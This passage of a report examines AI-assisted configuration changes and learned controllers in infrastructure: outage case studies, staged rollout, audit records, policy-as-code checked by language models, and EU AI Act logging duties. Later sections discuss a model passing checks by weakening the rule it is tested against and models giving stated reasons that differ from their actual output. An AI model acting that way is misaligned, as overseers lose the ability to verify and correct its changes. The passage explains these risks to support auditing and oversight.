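A model checker like Kivi, which tries every order of events, could probably have found the five steps with only two Enactors. But the modeller would have had to treat the Enactor's check and its later write as separate events. If the model combined them, the proof would succeed, but only for a safer system than the one AWS was running. A possible repair for the gap between the check and the write is to make each write conditional on the plan still being newer than the one in place.

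Cloudflare's software correctly detected that the file was too long, but it had no safe way to respond and crashed. Keeping the previous file would have preserved service. A proof that the bot model was robust or monotonic would not have helped, because the model never received a usable list of features.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a small part of the system, watches for problems, and extends it step by step if none appear. Cloudflare already released software this way. New versions went to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and an automated system could reverse a release. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached most of the network within seconds.

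After a second outage in December 2025, which also began with a configuration change, Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone to release configuration in stages. Cloudflare (2026) reports that its software now also keeps the last good configuration if it cannot read a new one. The company says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This prediction is plausible, but it is Cloudflare's own, and the fault has not recurred to test it.

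The potential benefit is large. If a bad file reaches 1% of a network and monitoring stops it after ten minutes, the harm equals six seconds of a complete outage, compared with about three hours for the November outage.

Releasing a file in stages takes time, though. If a full release takes 40 minutes and a new file is ready every five, eight newer files will be waiting before the first has reached everyone. The operator has to either update less often, which gives bots more time to adapt, or run several releases at once. Each file also needs its own staged release. At Cloudflare, a good file was no evidence that the next one, generated five minutes later, would also be good.

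Staged rollout works best for faults that appear immediately and affect many users. The DynamoDB defect depended on unlucky timing, so the software could have passed every stage and failed months later. Sage's failure on fast links with occasional loss could also go undetected at every stage, because such links may carry too little traffic to noticeably change the average.

A control loop can also behave well at a small scale and badly at full scale. In the example with two office links, suppose the operator starts with all the traffic on the north link and lets the learned weights steer 1% of it. The controller moves that 1% to the south link, where it stays because the north link is still busier. The same happens at 10% and at 40%. Once the learned weights steer more than half of the traffic, each move south makes the south link busier, so the controller moves the traffic back. An operator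 who went from 40% to 100% would discover this oscillation only at the last stage.

Safety measures can cause outages. In February 2026, as part of the programme that followed the 2025 outages, Cloudflare tried to replace a risky manual procedure with an automatic task meant to handle customers' requests to remove blocks of Internet addresses. Cloudflare says this change was the piece of configuration that broke and caused an outage on 20 February.

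### What case reports leave out

Companies rarely publish the number of changes that succeeded, so readers cannot tell from their reports how risky a learned controller is. Suppose an operator had ten outages in a year, two after changes by AI tools and eight after changes by people. The AI tools caused outages more than twice as often per change as people did if they made 10% of all changes, but less than half as often if they made 40%. Cloudflare gives a rare example of a total, reporting that one of its systems started more than 50 releases in a week, but it does not report how many had to be reversed.

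The published cases are also a selective sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers. By Amazon's description, the Cost Explorer outage was far too small to qualify, and the public learned of it because employees spoke to a newspaper. Reports of successes are selective too, because Google has more reason to publish a rule that saved computing resources than one that did well in the simulator but fell short in production.

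A company's own statements can differ on basic facts. Cloudflare's report on the November outage puts the main failure at about three hours, from 11:28 to 14:30. A post the company published a month later gives about two hours and ten minutes.

Causes are even harder to establish. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. The Financial Times reported that an internal note linked a series of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and that senior engineers would now have to approve such changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. Fortune (2026) reported that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting to discuss it, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

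Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved code written by AI, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, checking the change itself might have helped, but restricting the tool's permissions would not have, because a person with the proper permissions made the change.

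The deleted sentence doesn't settle the matter, because someone may have removed it for being embarrassing or for being wrong. Yet the OECD incident database entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) presents the AI explanation as fact and lists AWS among the affected services, which Amazon denies. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD notes that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A researcher who counted such entries would be counting news reports, some of them disputed, rather than confirmed failures.

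## Records, approval and legal duties

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what Kiro did, and outsiders can't determine who is right because the logs are private. Even an internal investigation can fail if nobody kept the right information. An operator therefore needs to record enough about each change for a third party to reconstruct why the system received that configuration, without relying on anyone's memory.

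### A complete record of one change

For example, in the no-transit network from the section on configuration proofs, router R1 attaches the tag 100:1 to every route from the provider ISP1, and R2 withholds routes with that tag from ISP2. A customer behind R3 has started to put the same tag on its own routes, so R2 withholds those too. An engineer asks a language model for a fix. Its first attempt makes R3 clear all tags on all sessions, and the verifier Lightyear rejects this because ISP1's routes would lose their tag at R3. The second attempt removes 100:1 only from the customer's routes.

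The names, times and version numbers in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | Model release of 3 March, prompt template 12 | Do other changes come from the same faulty version? |
| Inputs | The engineer's request and copies of the three router files, read at 10:02 | Did the model make a mistake, or was its copy of R3's file out of date? |
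| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 (how much the model's choices vary), seed 4117 | Was this file a typical answer or an unlucky draw? |
| Proposed changes | Both attempts, in full | Did the model write the faulty line, or did a person add it? |
| Applied change | Second attempt, unedited, on R3 at 10:31, with a copy of the previous file | What was R3 running, and what should engineers restore? |
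| Check results | Lightyear 1.4, no-transit specification 7: first attempt failed, second passed | Which specification did the change meet, and did that version of the tool have a known fault? |
| Approval | A second engineer, at 10:27, after reading the second attempt and both results | Who could have refused, and what did they know? |

Suppose six weeks later ISP2 receives a route from ISP1, and an auditor finds a line on R3 that clears all tags. The line is not in the applied change, so someone or something added it afterwards. If the applied change had included the line, the auditor would rerun the check with the recorded versions of the tool and the specification to find out why the change passed. With only the current router file, the auditor could not tell whether the line was in the applied change or added later, and would probably blame the model because its first attempt made the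 same mistake.

The approval field matters most when no approval was given. According to the Financial Times, the change that took down Cost Explorer did not require a second approval. An automatic approval also needs an entry that identifies the rule that allowed the change and the person who put that rule in force.

A controller such as Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, or 8.64 million a day, so no person can approve each one. A person should instead approve the release of the controller and its guard. Storage is less of a problem. If each set of readings took 200 bytes, a connection that ran all day would produce about 1.7 gigabytes. To store less, the operator could keep only the decisions in which the guard intervened and a random sample of the others, though an investigator might then lack the record of the decision they needed.

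The record also needs protection from later editing. A common method is to store a hash with each entry. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so if someone changes an old entry, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. An operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so a third party should hold a recent hash. The controller should not have permission to edit the record.

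### Replaying a decision and explaining it

To replay a decision, an auditor runs the recorded version of the program on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output. The original autoscaler from the section on control logic requests 6 replicas at a load of 0.4 with no errors. If the recorded output is 9, the program, the inputs or the record must be wrong.

An explanation has to identify what led to the decision and what would have changed it. Here the comparison unit removed 4 of the 10 replicas, and would have removed none if the error rate had been 0.4. This is easy to work out from a formula with two units. Replaying a decision takes no more skill for a network as large as Pensieve's, but explaining it is much harder.

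Replay helps to test explanations because the auditor can change one input and run the program again. Replaying a language model is less reliable because the company hosting it may change or withdraw it, and small rounding differences between runs can change a word even with the same seed. The operator should therefore store the full output instead of relying on regenerating it.

The reasons a language model gives for a change may not match the computation that produced the configuration, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. Operators often ask for these reasons and may file them as the explanation. If the model had described its first attempt as "removing the customer's tag", the description would have sounded right, but the file cleared every tag. The logged inputs and output are stronger evidence because separate software recorded them and anyone can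 run a verifier on the output. A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If the model attributes a line to a particular sentence in the request, an auditor can delete that sentence and run the request twenty times. If the line appears as often as before, the reason was probably wrong.

A decision can be wrong even when its citations are accurate and its record is complete. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a system that answers questions about an organisation's rules, such as whether a planned use of data is allowed. The system records the evidence it used, along with hashes, versions and times. On 600 tasks, the version with auditing filled in every required field, retrieved 98% of the relevant rules and cited only documents it had retrieved. Its decisions were right 53.8% of the time, but an auditor who checked only that the record was complete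 would have passed all 600. The model was small, the rules were mostly made up and one expert had decided the right answers, so the percentage itself means little for infrastructure.

The same experiment shows why a record should keep the proposed and final decisions separately. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues added fixed rules that could override the model, and accuracy rose to 61.2%. The rules changed 401 decisions, of which 181 went from wrong to right, 137 went from right to wrong, and 83 went from one wrong answer to another. The entire net gain came from one type of task, where the right answer was always to request human review. On risk classification, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. An operator who stored only final decisions would not know that the rules had lowered accuracy on that task.

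### Rules that a machine enforces

Some approvals can be automatic. In policy as code, an operator writes rules for infrastructure files as small programs, which run before each deployment and can block it. ("Policy" here means the operator's rules, not a controller's decision function.) Open Policy Agent is a widely used tool for this, with rules written in a language called Rego. Another, HashiCorp's Sentinel, has three levels of enforcement: a failed rule can produce only a warning, block the change unless an authorised person overrides the rule, or block the change outright. The record should include the enforcement level and any override.

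Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *ARPACCINO*, describe a system in which a language model writes such rules. In their example, the user asks to allow only virtual machines with 4 processor cores. In plain notation, the model's rule is:

reject the plan if, for any resource in the root module, cores ≠ 4.

The rule runs on the output of Terraform's "plan" command. It works for the example, which has one machine with 4 cores, but it has two gaps. It checks only the root module, which is the top level of a Terraform project. Larger projects usually declare machines in lower modules, so a 64-core machine there would pass. A machine with no listed number of cores would also pass, because the rule would have nothing to compare with 4. A syntax check would not detect either gap.

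The system, ARPaCCino, works as follows:

1. The model looks up documentation on Rego and writes the rule.
2. A program checks the syntax, and a human expert accepts or rejects the rule's meaning. If either check fails, the model tries again.
3. Terraform produces a plan from the infrastructure file, and Open Policy Agent applies the rule to it.
4. If the plan breaks the rule, the model edits the infrastructure file and returns to step 3.

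Romeo and colleagues tested it with five requests on one Terraform project. Without the checks, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, wrote a rule with valid syntax, even when given the documentation. In the full system, GPT-4o got all five right and Qwen3 got four. Claude Sonnet 4 got all five right with or without help. Three of the requests also required a change to the infrastructure file, and GPT-4o managed only one of these.

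This is reasonable evidence that a syntax checker helps weaker models write valid Rego, although it comes from only five requests. The claim that the system *ensures* correct meaning goes too far, because the expert in step 2 provides that assurance. Romeo and colleagues leave automatic checking of a rule's meaning to future work.

The expert is also the main protection against a more serious problem. If one model writes both the configuration and the rule that checks it, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose a user asks to keep customer data in Europe, and the model applies the request only to the main database, not its backups. It puts the backups in Virginia and writes a rule that checks only the main database, so the configuration passes.

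If the model misreads 5 requests in 100 and the rules contain the same misreadings, all 5 wrong files can pass. If someone else writes the rules and independently misreads 5% of requests, both will misread the same request about once in 400, and the wrong file will pass only if the two mistakes match. A second copy of the same model is not independent, because it is likely to misread the same requests.

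A model that can edit both the rule and the infrastructure file can also pass by weakening the rule. In ARPaCCino's workflow, the rule stays fixed once the expert has accepted it, and only the infrastructure file changes. An operator can enforce this by storing the rules where the model has no write permission. Running each rule on files that should fail is also useful, and the same precaution would have exposed the false proofs in the steel-mill audit tool. A test project with an 8-core machine in a lower module would have revealed the first gap in the 4-core rule.

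### The EU AI Act and critical digital infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running road traffic, utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity) or critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

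Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

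These articles don't list the fields a log must contain for infrastructure, so a log could probably comply without recording a random seed or the version of each checking tool. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because some of the errors Lightyear found at the cloud provider would have caused trouble only after a link failed, which could happen years later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the articles on logging and oversight. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

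The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aims such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft treats a controller as high-risk only if a national authority has also designated its deployer a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one data centre and not at another.

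An autoscaler for an online shop is almost certainly outside the high-risk category. It optimises performance, and an outage would cost money but not endanger anyone. In its examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes systems that optimise a network or predict its load. An autoscaler for a service that dispatches ambulances is a harder case, because too few replicas could delay an emergency call. It could resemble a traffic-light controller, which the Commission includes partly because ambulances could be obstructed, or a forecasting system for the electricity grid, which the Commission excludes because the link to any harm is indirect.

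How a cooling controller is classified depends on what it is for. If it only saves energy, and a separate conventional system shuts the servers down before they overheat, it resembles the Commission's example of a grid optimiser whose safety functions are handled elsewhere, which is excluded. If the controller itself has to prevent overheating, it is closer to the fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, which is included, and would probably be high-risk at a designated operator. A controller that does both jobs is not used "solely" for optimisation, so the exclusion would not apply. An operator can therefore reduce both the legal burden and the physical risk by installing an independent cut-off.

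The cooling controller is a less certain case than a fire alarm, because Recital 55 describes a safety component as something the infrastructure can function without, and a data centre cannot run for long without cooling. The Commission's examples are inconsistent on this condition. The Commission counts a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges as a safety component partly because the bridges can operate without it, but excludes a maintenance tool partly for the same reason. The amended definition has no such condition, and an article takes precedence over a recital, so the controller probably qualifies anyway.

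It is also unclear whether the exception for optimisation systems would cover an energy-saving controller that could ruin servers but not injure anyone. The amended definition covers the safety of "persons or property", while the exception mentions only "health and safety".

The most awkward legal question for learned controllers may be whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030. Neither the amendment's articles nor its recital on this exemption settles whether new weights in the same network are enough, so an operator who retrains every week could keep the exemption indefinitely or lose it in the first week.

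In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the Commission's guidance as a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The others are still in development, so operators have no harmonised standard for logging or human oversight.
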